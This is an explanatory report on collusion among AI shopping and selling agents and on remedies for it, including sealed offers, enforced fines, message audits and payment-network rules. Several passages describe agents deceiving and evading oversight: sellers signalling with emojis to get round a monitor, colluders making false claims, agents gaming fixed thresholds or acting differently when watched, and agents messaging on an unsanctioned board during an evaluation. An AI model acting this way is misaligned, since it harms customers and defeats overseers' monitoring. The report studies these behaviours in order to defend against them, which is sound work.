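
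Sanctions have reduced collusion among simple pricing programs. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing platforms. Whenever a program charged more than the market average, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward it learned from. Collusion fell almost to zero as they raised the penalty. The programs adjusted because they were still learning, whereas a language-model agent in use may have finished its training.

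In one leniency proposal, a platform promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the other sellers retaliate by cutting theirs. Every seller then wants to be first, so the collusive agreement should collapse before the platform has to pay anyone. A badly calibrated reward could instead encourage collusion, because agents might take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect it.

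### Attribution, copies and adaptation

A marketplace has to decide who caused the problem before it can punish anyone for Ana's $980 chair. Company A rewarded completed deals, company B's agent didn't mention the $800 chair, and both agents may run on a model from a third company. Idowu and colleagues add that even with full access to a model, investigators may not be able to trace collusion to a specific part of its training. A marketplace could avoid the question by fining every seller whose prices look collusive, but that would punish some innocent sellers.

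A company can easily replace a banned copy of its agent, so penalising the company makes more sense. For instance, the marketplace could hold a deposit from the company and keep part of it for each proven case of collusion, whichever copy was responsible.

Agents may also adapt to the rule. If a detector flags shops whose prices stay within 1% of each other, colluding agents can keep theirs 2% apart. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing at random as well as after an alarm, so that agents can't learn when to behave. A detector also has to separate harmful cooperation from the ordinary cooperation that the marketplace exists to support, and people may not know what competitive behaviour looks like in a new kind of market.

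### A sealed offer for Ana's chair

Market design could prevent some coalitions without anyone having to prove they exist. Idowu and colleagues recommend single-round exchanges in which no agent sees the others' current offers. They also suggest limiting messages to the information a task needs and removing or filtering free text.

Suppose a marketplace redesigns Ana's purchase along these lines. Her agent can send only this form:

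```json
{
  "item": "desk_chair",
  "required": ["back_support"],
  "optional": ["armrests"],
  "deliver_by": "2026-10-09",
  "offers_close": "2026-10-07T15:00:00Z"
}
```

The form has no field for a budget, so the agent can't reveal Ana's $1,000 limit. Each shop may submit one sealed offer containing a product number, a total price and a delivery date. When the deadline passes, ordinary software opens the offers and picks the cheapest chair that meets the requirements. If Ana values armrests at $50, the software can subtract $50 from the price of any chair that has them before comparing prices.

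Suppose two rival shops offer suitable chairs at $840 and $870. The original shop would lose the sale if it offered only its $980 chair, so it now has a reason to offer the $800 one. Ana saves $180 even though her agent still doesn't bargain and company A still rewards completed deals.

If Ana's agent receives the offers as they arrive, it could tell the favoured shop that the best rival price is $840, and the shop could raise its $800 chair to $839. The marketplace can prevent this by holding all the offers until the deadline. Without a marketplace, each shop could first send a hash of its offer combined with a random number, then reveal the offer and the number after the deadline. The hash stops the shop from changing its price, and the random number stops others from finding the price by hashing every likely amount. Somebody would still have to penalise a shop that refused to reveal an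 offer it regretted.

Much of this fits into the existing protocols. An A2A message can carry the form as structured data, and an extension could define the fields and require every visiting agent to use them. A marketplace could instead provide an MCP tool that accepts only those fields. A gateway can reject any message that contains anything else. The protocols can't by themselves get competing shops to use the same deadline or keep agents from talking elsewhere.

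Ana loses some useful bargaining. The sales agent can't ask what kind of back pain she has, and almost every chair manufacturer would tick a box for "good back support". The shop might take $60 off if she could wait until Monday, when its van will be in her area anyway. She would happily agree, but the form has no place for the suggestion. The marketplace could add fields for flexible delivery, trade-ins and bundles, but each new field gives agents another place to hide a signal. A sealed form therefore suits an ordinary chair much better than a custom-built desk.

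An agent could use the cents in an offer of $839.17 to signal to a partner, since they can take 100 different values. Requiring whole dollars removes that channel with almost no downside. Restricting messages can also weaken leniency, because an agent that may send only offers can't report a cartel. The marketplace would need a separate channel for reports.

### Sellers with five characters

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when sellers can't talk freely. Five agents sold metal that cost them $80 per lot to five agents that valued it at $100. Each session lasted 30 rounds, and both sides could change their offers every round. The researchers treated $90, which would split the gains evenly, as the competitive price.

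In some sessions, the sellers could send each other one message a round. In others, an overseer read the messages, and the researchers warned the sellers in their prompt that they could lose their trading licence for colluding. If the overseer gave the messages its highest score for collusion, it limited every seller to five characters a message for the rest of the session. The researchers also tested a message in which the chief executive threatened to decommission agents whose profit margins were too low.

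| What the sellers faced | Average trade price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $86.18–89.69 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $88.06–92.87 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $85.15–87.30 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $95.84–96.60 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure for profit | $96.16 | $95.65–96.55 |

Unlike the comparison between Vending-Bench and the pricing experiment, this experiment isolates the effect of letting sellers communicate. Messages raised the average price by $2.81, but the two intervals overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The sellers also earned less in total when they could talk, about $451 compared with $613, apparently because they held out for prices that buyers refused, though those intervals overlap too.

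The overseer lowered prices by about $4 when nobody pressed the sellers for profit, but those prices had been only 52 cents above the competitive level, so there was hardly any overcharge to remove. Pressure for profit produced a much larger overcharge, which the overseer reduced by only ten cents. Sellers under pressure may have kept their prices high without colluding. Either way, a company that threatens its agent over margins can cancel the effect of a monitor.

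Sellers still tried to coordinate when their messages had a character limit, switching to emojis and single characters such as "~" for keeping prices steady and "↓" for lowering them. A sales agent seldom needs to write to a rival's sales agent, so a shop could have its gateway block such messages entirely. That would be more effective than a character limit, and the shop wouldn't need anyone else's permission. But a shop that wants higher prices has no reason to block these messages, so a marketplace would have to impose the rule on all its sellers.

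### A written ban and an enforced rule

Adding a ban on collusion to an agent's prompt takes almost no effort. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared such a ban with rules that carry fines. In every round, two language-model sellers each decided how much of two products to make. They couldn't message each other.

The experiment replicates a 2024 study in which sellers could gain by dividing a market. The price of each product was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity of that product the two sellers made. In one version, one seller could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other seller's costs were reversed. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for about $63. If each makes only its cheaper product, it sells 60 units at $70 and raises its profit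 from $1,444 to $1,800 a round. Customers then pay 11% more per unit and buy 18% less.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 to 4 according to how far the sellers had divided the products between them, compared with the competitive outcome. They ran 90 markets under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion and market division in the sellers' prompts, and public rules enforced by a program.

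The enforcement program used fixed thresholds and no language model. It checked for sudden changes by both sellers in the same direction, output that stayed unusually similar, one seller dominating a product, and a seller concentrating on a single product. A first violation brought a warning. Further violations brought fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. Sellers could earn relief by returning to competitive behaviour for two rounds. Every round, both sellers saw a notice of their status and the penalties. The program recorded its decisions in a log that it could add to but not rewrite.

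| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a grade of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with a grade of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the grade in all six model combinations tested. The written ban had mixed effects. It reduced the average grade from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

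The earlier condition for a profitable coalition helps explain why fines worked. In the 2024 study's example, dividing the market gains each seller $356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which deters a seller who expects to be fined at least 56% of the time. The required chance falls to 26% for a 75% fine and 20% for a 100% fine. A warning costs nothing, which may be why sellers often went on to be fined. The program acted in 81 of the 90 markets, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

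The result may overstate the benefit to customers. The grade depends on market concentration and specialisation, which the enforcement program also monitored, so sellers could have improved their grade by learning to stay below the program's thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. The 16% fall in profit is consistent with more competition, but the fines account for some of it. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices that announced them.

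A market operator would have to run these rules, because whoever runs them must be able to see both sellers' output and take their money. A2A could carry the notices and a gateway could keep the log, but one seller's gateway can't detect whether that seller dominates the market.

In other experiments, prompts did have some effect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning lowered the prices of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers but left them above the competitive level. Companies should probably ban collusion in their agents' prompts, since doing so takes little effort, but they shouldn't rely on the ban to work.

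### New sellers and mixed models

Garra also tested two remedies that changed the market. One reduced sellers' payoffs by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging, which brought prices close to the competitive level. The other added a seller, an "active random entrant", which had the largest effect and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with such an entrant. A real seller, however, would enter only if it expected to make money. Garra describes the evidence as preliminary.

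Competition among French mobile operators changed in a similar way. Idowu and colleagues cite research finding that the three established companies avoided offering low-cost plans until Free Mobile entered in 2012, then introduced cheap brands of their own. A2A makes it easier for new shops to reach shopping agents, but a marketplace would still have to list those shops fairly and keep its fees low enough for them to join.

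Mixing models from different vendors is a less promising remedy. Without rules, the three mixed pairs in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had an average collusion grade of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for the three pairs of identical models. Agrawal and colleagues found that a mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers charged $89.37 on average, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 sellers alone and $88.63 for Claude sellers alone. The mixed group also had the highest average profit, though its interval overlaps with the others. These results fit the earlier finding that differences in patience or access to data weaken collusion more than differences in model size, so marketplace operators seeking variety would need to consider more than the models' vendors.

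### Checking messages and claims

Some remedies depend on an auditor who can recognise a coalition. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading the agents' messages is enough to recognise one. They gave teams of agents a shared job, such as allocating software tasks or scheduling meetings, and opened a private channel between two members. They measured whether the pair did better than the rest of the team, and asked another language model to rate the pair's messages for collusion.

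With no instruction to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, but the messages became clearly more suspicious in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, each measure rose in 15 models. Reading messages may therefore catch agents that openly plan to favour themselves but miss pairs that gain an advantage quietly. Some agents also planned in their messages to collude but then did not.

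The result for pairs without instructions is weak. If a private channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, the advantage would still rise in at least 11 of 19 models about one time in three. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy.

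Auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion in the experiments, and so did checking agents' claims against shared data. Successful colluders tended to make false claims that were hard to check. In Ana's case, the sales agent might claim that the $980 chair was the only suitable one in stock, and a query to the stock system would show that this was false.

A company that controls all its agents can build both remedies into a gateway that copies private messages to an auditor and looks up claims through MCP. Between companies, checking claims would require the shop to share its stock data with Ana's agent, although a marketplace that already lists the shop's products could check them for her. The marketplace should start with the agents that control something everyone needs, because coalitions in a simulated hospital succeeded more reliably when they included the agent that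 allocated shared resources.

### Prices that look innocent one shop at a time

An auditor who examines each seller separately can miss collusion. Suppose two shops each charge $800 on half of all days and $900 on the other half. If they choose independently, at least one charges $800 on 75% of days, and a shopper who always picks the cheaper shop pays $825 on average. If they always choose the same price, she pays $850 on average. Each shop's own price history is the same in both cases, so the auditor can detect the extra $25 only by comparing the two histories day by day.

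*Collusion with Competitive Marginals (2026)* argues that when bidding agents share a foundation model and never communicate, any test that reads one agent's bids at a time is no better than chance at detecting collusion. Comparing agents' bids helps, but honest sellers' prices also move together, and longer records don't remove the uncertainty about how closely. Some weak coordination will therefore remain undetectable. A seller's own gateway holds only half of the data needed for the comparison, so a market operator or an outside auditor would have to run it.

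### Forcing one seller to cheat

When prices are clearly too high, the right remedy still depends on the cause. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) propose a direct test of whether sellers punish price cuts. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compare how the rival behaves in the copy and in the original. Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the test cuts one price to $1.63. If the rival also drops to $1.63, it has matched the whole cut. A seller maximizing only the current round's profit would typically match between 29% and 44% of the cut, so a larger response suggests punishment.

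Tran and Yu trained some copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that always copied the agent's last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting it. Both sets of agents could earn almost the full monopoly profit when paired with copies of themselves. But the agents trained against the copying rival completely ignored a forced price cut, while those trained against the undercutter matched it in full. This matching made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, so it did not reliably punish cheating.

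In the first kind of market, a shop could raise its profit by cutting its price, because its rival wouldn't respond. Telling the owner this might be enough to lower prices. In the second kind, the owner would lose money by cutting the price, so a remedy has to change the incentives, perhaps by hiding discounts from the rival or guaranteeing the revenue of the first seller to cut its price.

Most of the untrained language models that Tran and Yu tested didn't punish price cuts either, and only one of nine did in the pricing game. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so remarks like those in the earlier pricing experiment are poor evidence that an agent would punish a cheater.

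A2A and MCP can't provide this test because it requires working copies of the agents and the market. A developer or a certification laboratory could run it before release, though commercial models make it harder. When Tran and Yu ran two identical copies, open models on their own servers gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls, while models accessed through OpenAI's service did so in only 23–45%. This variation adds noise, so an auditor of a commercial agent would need more trials. A marketplace could try a rougher version by paying one shop to run a real discount for a day and watching how its rivals respond.

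## What is known from agents in use

Agents from two companies can form a coalition only if they deal with each other, so Ana's risk depends on how many deals agents from different companies make with each other. The usual adoption figures don't measure this. A developer who tries MCP for an afternoon may count as a user, just like a shop whose sales agent serves a thousand outside customers a day.

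### Endorsements, downloads and live traffic

The most widely repeated figure for A2A is "more than 150 organisations", up from just over 50 a year earlier. It comes from *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), a Linux Foundation press release for the protocol's first anniversary. The release counts organisations that "support" the standard without defining the term, so the total may include companies that have only endorsed the idea as well as those that run A2A agents every day. The release also reports production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations, but it names no customers there and gives no message counts. Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms, which makes it available to many companies that may never turn it on.

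Two AI Central publications repeat the figure. *Protocols in Production* gives it alongside the conclusion that the adoption question is "largely settled", and *Ungovernable By Definition* also uses it. Both rely on the same count, made by the organisation that hosts the protocol.

AI Central reports 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's Python and TypeScript software kits by February 2026, and more than 10,000 published servers. The download figure fits Anthropic's later report of a fourfold rise to over 400 million, but repeated automatic downloads probably inflate both. A published server may have no users. According to AI Central, Huawei's agent platform launched in September 2026 with more than 6,000 ready-made MCP components, so a catalogue can grow quickly before anyone uses what is in it.

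Live traffic is better evidence. Postman, which sells tools for building APIs (the interfaces through which programs use a service), runs its own MCP server. Under30CEO's *API First Companies Lead the Race to Serve AI Agents* reports that agents' requests through it grew 3.3 times between May and October and passed 2 million a month. Just over half of the calls created or changed something rather than only looking it up. But this is one company's service, and the agents were using a tool, not bargaining with other agents that had interests of their own.

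A much lower figure for A2A appeared in November 2026 in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for the advertising trade. According to a picture caption, 5 out of 22 AI firms use the protocol, but the caption doesn't name the firms or define "use". Even if the 22 were a random sample from a large population, the true share could lie between about 8% and 45%. The figure doesn't contradict the Linux Foundation's, because 150 companies can endorse a standard that most AI firms don't run.

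In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, a partner at the consultancy Emerton Data says the firm uses MCP heavily and A2A rather little. Its clients still build agents for a single task, such as gathering documents or doing basic calculations. These agents need data and tools, which MCP supplies, but they don't need to communicate with other agents.

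Agents from different companies may interact more often than the low use of A2A suggests. The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, has published sample agents for buying and selling ads. According to Rijo, they use MCP as the main route and A2A for conversational queries. If a seller puts its agent behind an MCP tool, a buyer's agent can deal with it through what looks like an ordinary tool call, and a count of A2A messages alone would miss the deal.

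Several surveys in 2026, including Postman's, asked companies how far they had got with AI agents. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports Deloitte's survey, Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports one by Tata Consultancy Services, and Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it* reports one by the trade body IAB Europe.

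| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Postman | More than 8,900 people who build and manage APIs | 56% are trying or running MCP, and 25% have agents calling APIs in live systems |
| Deloitte | 501 senior leaders at US companies | 15% have scaled up systems in which several agents work together |
| Tata Consultancy Services | More than 1,300 executives in 25 countries | 9% use agents that can safely coordinate work across company applications |
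| IAB Europe | 47 European advertising businesses | 36 have no agentic system in everyday use, or only one that people direct or plan alongside |

None of these results separates agents that work with a colleague's agent from those that work with an outsider's. All of Deloitte's 15% could be running their agents only in-house, which would fit what Reid and colleagues heard from the organisations they consulted. Many of the 15% also use their agents for low-risk work with little return, so even these leaders may be letting their agents make very few purchases.

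Adoption of shopping protocols is easier to check independently, because a shop that uses one has to publish a file that anyone can look for. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google launched with Shopify, Walmart and others in January 2026, lets a shop declare what an agent can do there, and it works with AP2's mandates. PPC Land reports that Originality.ai scanned more than 3 million websites in May 2026 and found 26 that had implemented UCP, or fewer than one in 100,000. The number may have grown a great deal since, but four months after launch few of the scanned sites used the protocol, despite its many well-known backers.

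x402 payments leave an even more public trail, since they settle on a blockchain. Their number and value can still mislead. Somebody who controls two wallets can pass the same dollar back and forth 1,000 times and create $1,000 of apparent trade. The motive might be to test software, to make a service look popular or to qualify for a reward. An analyst can remove payments between wallets that obviously share an owner, but a careful owner can hide the link. Totals for x402 therefore overstate real purchases by an amount that depends on how well the analyst filters them.

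### Has coordination become cheaper?

The most specific estimate of savings from a shared standard comes from advertising. *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of Adform, puts the work of custom integrations for ad deals at 250 to 350 days, compared with 50 on a shared standard. If he is right, a standard saves 80–86% of the work. These figures are estimates, not measurements. Adform sells software to both buyers and sellers of online ads and pays engineers to build these integrations, so it would benefit from a standard.

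The industry also has two standards, the Ad Context Protocol and the IAB Tech Lab's Agentic Advertising Management Protocols. The IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer counted thirteen functions that both cover, including seller discovery, price negotiation and human approval before an agent spends money, PPC Land reported. If each standard took 50 days to support, a company supporting both would need 100 days and save 60–71%. Schlosser himself says very little money passes through either.

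The same duplication is appearing elsewhere. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists half a dozen other protocols for agents. One of these, Agentic Resource Discovery, by authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, addresses A2A's lack of a standard way to search for unfamiliar services. Branscombe too notes that whoever controls the search can influence what agents find. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, calls the situation a "land grab".

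Marketers often claim that MCP makes agent deployment 40–60% faster. Dubach looked for the source of this figure and found no survey, case study or named company behind it (*MCP vs A2A in 2026*).

Cost per task is hard to interpret too. In an opinion on AI agents, summarised by PPC Land, the French competition authority cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that using an agent to coordinate a complex, multi-step task cost $1.20 on average in 2026. A single response cost 4 cents in 2023. The 2026 agent does far more work, so the comparison doesn't show that coordination became thirty times more expensive. For Ana, who values her time at $30 an hour, $1.20 is worth less than two and a half minutes. The estimate is also a poor guide to the cost of a coalition, which may add only a few messages to an ordinary sale.

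Companies that have tried to connect their agents still find it hard. In Deloitte's survey, 67% of leaders named the cost and complexity of integration as a barrier, 70% named an inability to trust and govern agents, and 72% lacked a unified store of data. Adopting a protocol doesn't organize a company's data. It also doesn't settle which department goes first, a problem that EY's Julie Linn Teigland describes in TechTarget. When a salesperson updates a customer record, agents for commissions, billing and forecasts may all try to act on it, and the company has to set the priorities itself.

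Early results with customers are mixed as well. Walmart's checkout inside ChatGPT, built on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, converted three times worse than ordinary links to its website, according to PPC Land. Many advertising companies may not know how well their agents perform. Of 29 businesses that IAB Europe asked how they evaluate AI tools, five had no formal measurement. The 21 that rated AI in their current ad operations gave it an average of 2.76 out of 5 (Rijo, 2026, *IAB Europe finds 86% use AI for marketing*).

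Of these figures, only Schlosser's compares the same job with and without a shared standard. The argument that protocols lower costs in practice therefore relies mostly on the earlier reasoning about adapters and on claims by companies with a vested interest.

### Which safeguards companies use

In Postman's survey, 56% of respondents were trying or running MCP and 22% had security controls for it, so at least 34% were using it without such controls. Some of this use was presumably experimentation on a developer's own computer, where little can go wrong. Forty percent of respondents had not addressed how agents identify themselves and store credentials.

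Scans of MCP servers don't rely on what companies say about themselves, but the results depend heavily on which servers the researchers examine. In 2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the public internet and examined 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. Another security company, Astrix, examined the code of more than 5,200 open-source servers the same year and found that 88% needed some kind of credential. The two results are compatible because Knostic looked for exposed servers, and a server may need a credential for the database behind it without requiring one from its callers.

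Astrix also found that 53% of the servers relied on keys or passwords that rarely change, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Such keys can have limits too, but they are harder than OAuth tokens to restrict to one task or trace to one copy of an agent. Both scans predate MCP's July 2026 revision, but authorization is still optional, so the open servers didn't have to change.

Developers disclose little about how they test their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents. For 25, the developers had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Developers may run good tests and keep the results private, but Ana can't use unpublished results to check whether an agent accepts first offers too easily before she chooses it.

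The French authority measured something closer to principal visibility. In May 2026 it put 350 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, then compared the websites each visited with those it cited. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4% of the questions but cited it in only 1.0% of the answers. For Wikipedia, the figures were 32.0% and 3.5%. The authority could see the difference because it used the developers' interface, which returns a list of the sources consulted. A shopper who reads only the answer would have little idea which sources shaped it. The authority treats its test as illustrative and warns against drawing firm conclusions from it.

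Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, surveyed 685 chief information officers in eight countries. Only 10% said their organisation could reliably identify and contain a problem agent within one to two hours, according to The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026). An agent that accepts first offers within seconds could make many bad purchases in that time.

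In the same survey, 80% of these officers in the United Arab Emirates had seen an agent act against the company's intentions or policy while staying within its technical limits. Dataiku's head of AI strategy says that 62% caught the problem before it did harm, the highest share of any country in the study. Dataiku has a commercial interest in such findings, and the result doesn't distinguish an agent that misread an instruction from one that sided with a supplier. It still suggests that permissions often allow conduct that a principal would reject, as the $1,000 limit allowed the $980 chair in Ana's case.

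IAB Europe found that 78% of its 50 survey respondents had named a person or team responsible for AI, but only 48% had guidelines specific to marketing. Digiday reports that among companies that offered training, fewer than a quarter covered how to check an agent's independent actions and when to step in. These figures are only a rough guide because the sample is small, and IAB Europe is a trade body that represents the industry it surveyed.

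### Moltbook and the July 2026 message board

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents could post, comment and vote, while people were only supposed to watch. Within days, visitors were sharing posts in which agents appeared to discuss their owners, invent a religion and propose private languages. Some observers saw this as a first glimpse of agents organising themselves.

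In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that Moltbook's database, which the site had left exposed, contained 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The site had no way to check whether a language model ran an account, and a person could post under an agent's name with a simple web request. Even a post that a model did write might have followed its owner's instructions word for word.

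These doubts make coalitions harder to identify. If one owner tells 88 agents to praise the same product, they look like 88 independent agents that agree, but they all serve the same owner, who approves of what they are doing. The deception may harm other readers, but no agent has acted against the person it works for. To find a coalition on Moltbook, a researcher would first have to establish which accounts had different owners and what those owners had asked for, which the posts don't show.

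Moltbook shows that thousands of people will connect their agents to a site where strangers' agents can write to them. An agent with access to its owner's email or calendar could read a post and act on it. The site had its own interface for posting, so A2A's protections, such as signed Agent Cards and declared authentication requirements, did not apply.

A more serious case involved agents from a single company, OpenAI. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents were taking part in a security evaluation, so the case is not direct evidence about agents that shop or negotiate for customers. It does show that agents can communicate extensively through a channel their company has not approved.

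Safeguards in a protocol apply only to traffic that uses the protocol. If company A requires signed cards, narrow tokens and a full log for every A2A conversation, those conversations become safer, but the rules don't cover a comment its agent leaves on a public website or a note in a document that another company's agent can open. Company A therefore has to restrict where its agent can connect, as well as what it may do over the approved route. However, a shopping agent that can reach only approved addresses can't visit a new shop until somebody adds it. A company could soften the restriction by letting the agent read any public page but write or send data only through the gateway. Some information could still leak through the addresses the agent requests, so the gateway should record those too.

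### Agents that combine against a customer

The surveys, scans and incidents described here include no case of agents from different companies combining against a customer through A2A or MCP.

Part of the reason may be that agents have had few opportunities. Most companies in the surveys still keep their agents on simple or closely supervised work. The French authority estimates that AI agents send less than 5% of the traffic to the country's online shops, though it expects nearly 25% by 2030. Advertising buyers also seem content to stay involved. According to Schlosser, people "don't crave for autonomy they crave for assistance". A media buyer who knows the usual prices and approves every order would stop some bad deals. Ana knows much less about chairs, and would probably have approved the $980 chair if it was the only one her agent showed her.

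A coalition could also have formed without anyone recognising it. Surveys cover only what companies have noticed, and company A noticed nothing odd about Ana's purchase. Customers who overpay by a few dollars seldom complain, and those who do usually blame the shop. A case would become public only if someone had records from both sides and a reason to publish them. Price-fixing among people often stays hidden for years for similar reasons, even though the people involved know what they are doing and could confess.

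Buyers' and sellers' agents may often come from the same company, which gives some reason to keep studying whether copies of the same model find it easier to reach a deal that suits them both. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together accounted for more than 84% of the global AI agent sector in May 2026, according to data that the French authority cites. If each had a 28% share, and buyers and sellers chose their agents independently, the chance that both sides had an agent from the same one of these companies would be 3 × 0.28² ≈ 24%. It would be higher if the same 84% were split unequally. The real figure could differ a lot, because shops may buy their sales agents from other suppliers.

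Customers can't easily protect themselves by comparing agents. Many people use several at once, but the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, finds that they face major technical limits when they try to move their information between agents or make the agents work together. Ana could ask a second agent to check the first one's purchase, but she might have to explain her back trouble, budget and delivery times again.

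A marketplace could produce better evidence by auditing a random sample of purchases in which both sides used agents. For each purchase, the auditor would examine the stock check, the offers and the principal's instructions to judge whether the buyer could have had something better for less. If an audit of 1,000 purchases found no coalitions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. On a marketplace with 100,000 such purchases a day, that would mean up to about 300 coalitions a day.

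## Who can require these safeguards

A marketplace can order an audit of purchases on its own platform, but nobody has that power over agents that meet on the open web. Reid and colleagues build their study around this difference. They sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two agents in the system share, and they identify who could act on each risk.

### Three tiers of governance

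Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change any agent's instructions, permissions or records on its own authority. Reid and colleagues don't list collusion among this tier's failures, most of which are misunderstandings and errors that spread. That may be too optimistic, because two coding agents at the same company could approve each other's weak work. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can agree on a mistake without any coalition. They cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. A company that uses one agent to check another may therefore miss errors that both are prone to make.

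Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate or take from a mediator such as a marketplace. Reid and colleagues first discuss collusion at this tier, because the agents' owners now have competing interests. Sellers usually gain from collusion, so the common rules would have to make monitoring compulsory and require each seller to share its results. The marketplace could then automatically suspend the agents involved. Reid and colleagues also suggest telling an agent in some tests that it is being evaluated and in others that nobody is watching. An agent that behaves differently in the two cases could pass an inspection and collude afterwards.

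In open environments, no authority covers all the agents, and a coalition can corrupt the systems that others use to decide whom to trust. One company could have many agents recommend the same shop under different names, as an owner could on Moltbook. Each company can still restrict its own agent and treat every stranger as a possible attacker, but further protection depends on shared systems that mostly don't exist. For example, no widely trusted body issues identities to agents across the open web. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to arrange this, and report that none has taken on the job.

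Ana could buy her chair in any of the three tiers.

| Tier | How Ana buys the chair | Who could best prevent the $980 sale |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | The shop runs both her shopping assistant and the sales agent | The shop, by changing how it scores the two agents |
| Federated | Company A's agent meets the sales agent on a marketplace with common rules | The marketplace, by requiring sealed offers or several quotes |
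| Open | Company A's agent finds the shop on the web | Company A, by rewarding savings instead of completed deals |

Ana can set a lower limit or choose another agent in every tier, though she may not know that she should. Company B could program its sales agent to mention cheaper chairs, but its customer is the shop. A payment network can set conditions for accepting an agent's payment. A regulator can set rules in advance or investigate afterwards.

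The singular tier gives one organisation complete control. In this example that organisation is the seller, which earns more from the $980 chair, so governance by a single company is reassuring only if the company's interests match Ana's. The federated tier has a similar weakness. Reid and colleagues treat a marketplace's own agent as just another participant, but a marketplace that both writes the rules and sells chairs could favour its own agent. An outside auditor would have to check how the marketplace applies its rules.

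A shop may also misjudge its tier. If it built its sales agent for human customers, it may believe it governs every agent involved, until a customer such as Ana sends her own agent.

### Points of leverage

Each place to put a safeguard gives a different party the power to enforce it.

| Where the rule sits | Who enforces it | What a company risks by ignoring it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
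| Optional field in a standard | Nobody | Nothing | Companies can leave it out |
| Required field in a standard | Other companies' software | Rejected messages | The entry can be false |
| Conformance test | The standard's maintainers or a certifier | Losing the right to claim compliance | It covers only what the standard requires |
| Registry of approved agents | The registry's operator | Becoming harder to find | Agents can meet elsewhere |
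| Gateway | The company that runs it | Blocked requests | It covers only traffic that passes through it |
| Marketplace terms | The marketplace | Suspension and lost sales | The marketplace may profit from bad deals |
| Payment-network rules | Card networks and banks | Refund costs or loss of card payments | The network doesn't see the bargaining |

A conformance test for A2A could check that company A's agent sends valid messages, but an agent could pass and still accept the first offer it gets. Catching that would take a test of behaviour, such as 200 trial purchases in which a cheaper chair is available if the agent asks. A registry could admit only agents that pass such a test. Its operator would have to retest them after every significant update, and the number of entries could grow faster than people can review them. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute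 which found that the share of tools in MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

Payment networks have the widest reach because their rules can bind companies that share no marketplace. They can also identify purchases made by agents. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each see when an agent has made a purchase.

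The networks have used their position to spread a safeguard before. In October 2015, the main US card networks began holding shops that couldn't read chips liable for many losses from counterfeit cards. No law required shops to buy chip readers, but going without them became expensive. A network could likewise make company A refund any disputed purchase if the company has no record that its agent looked for alternatives.

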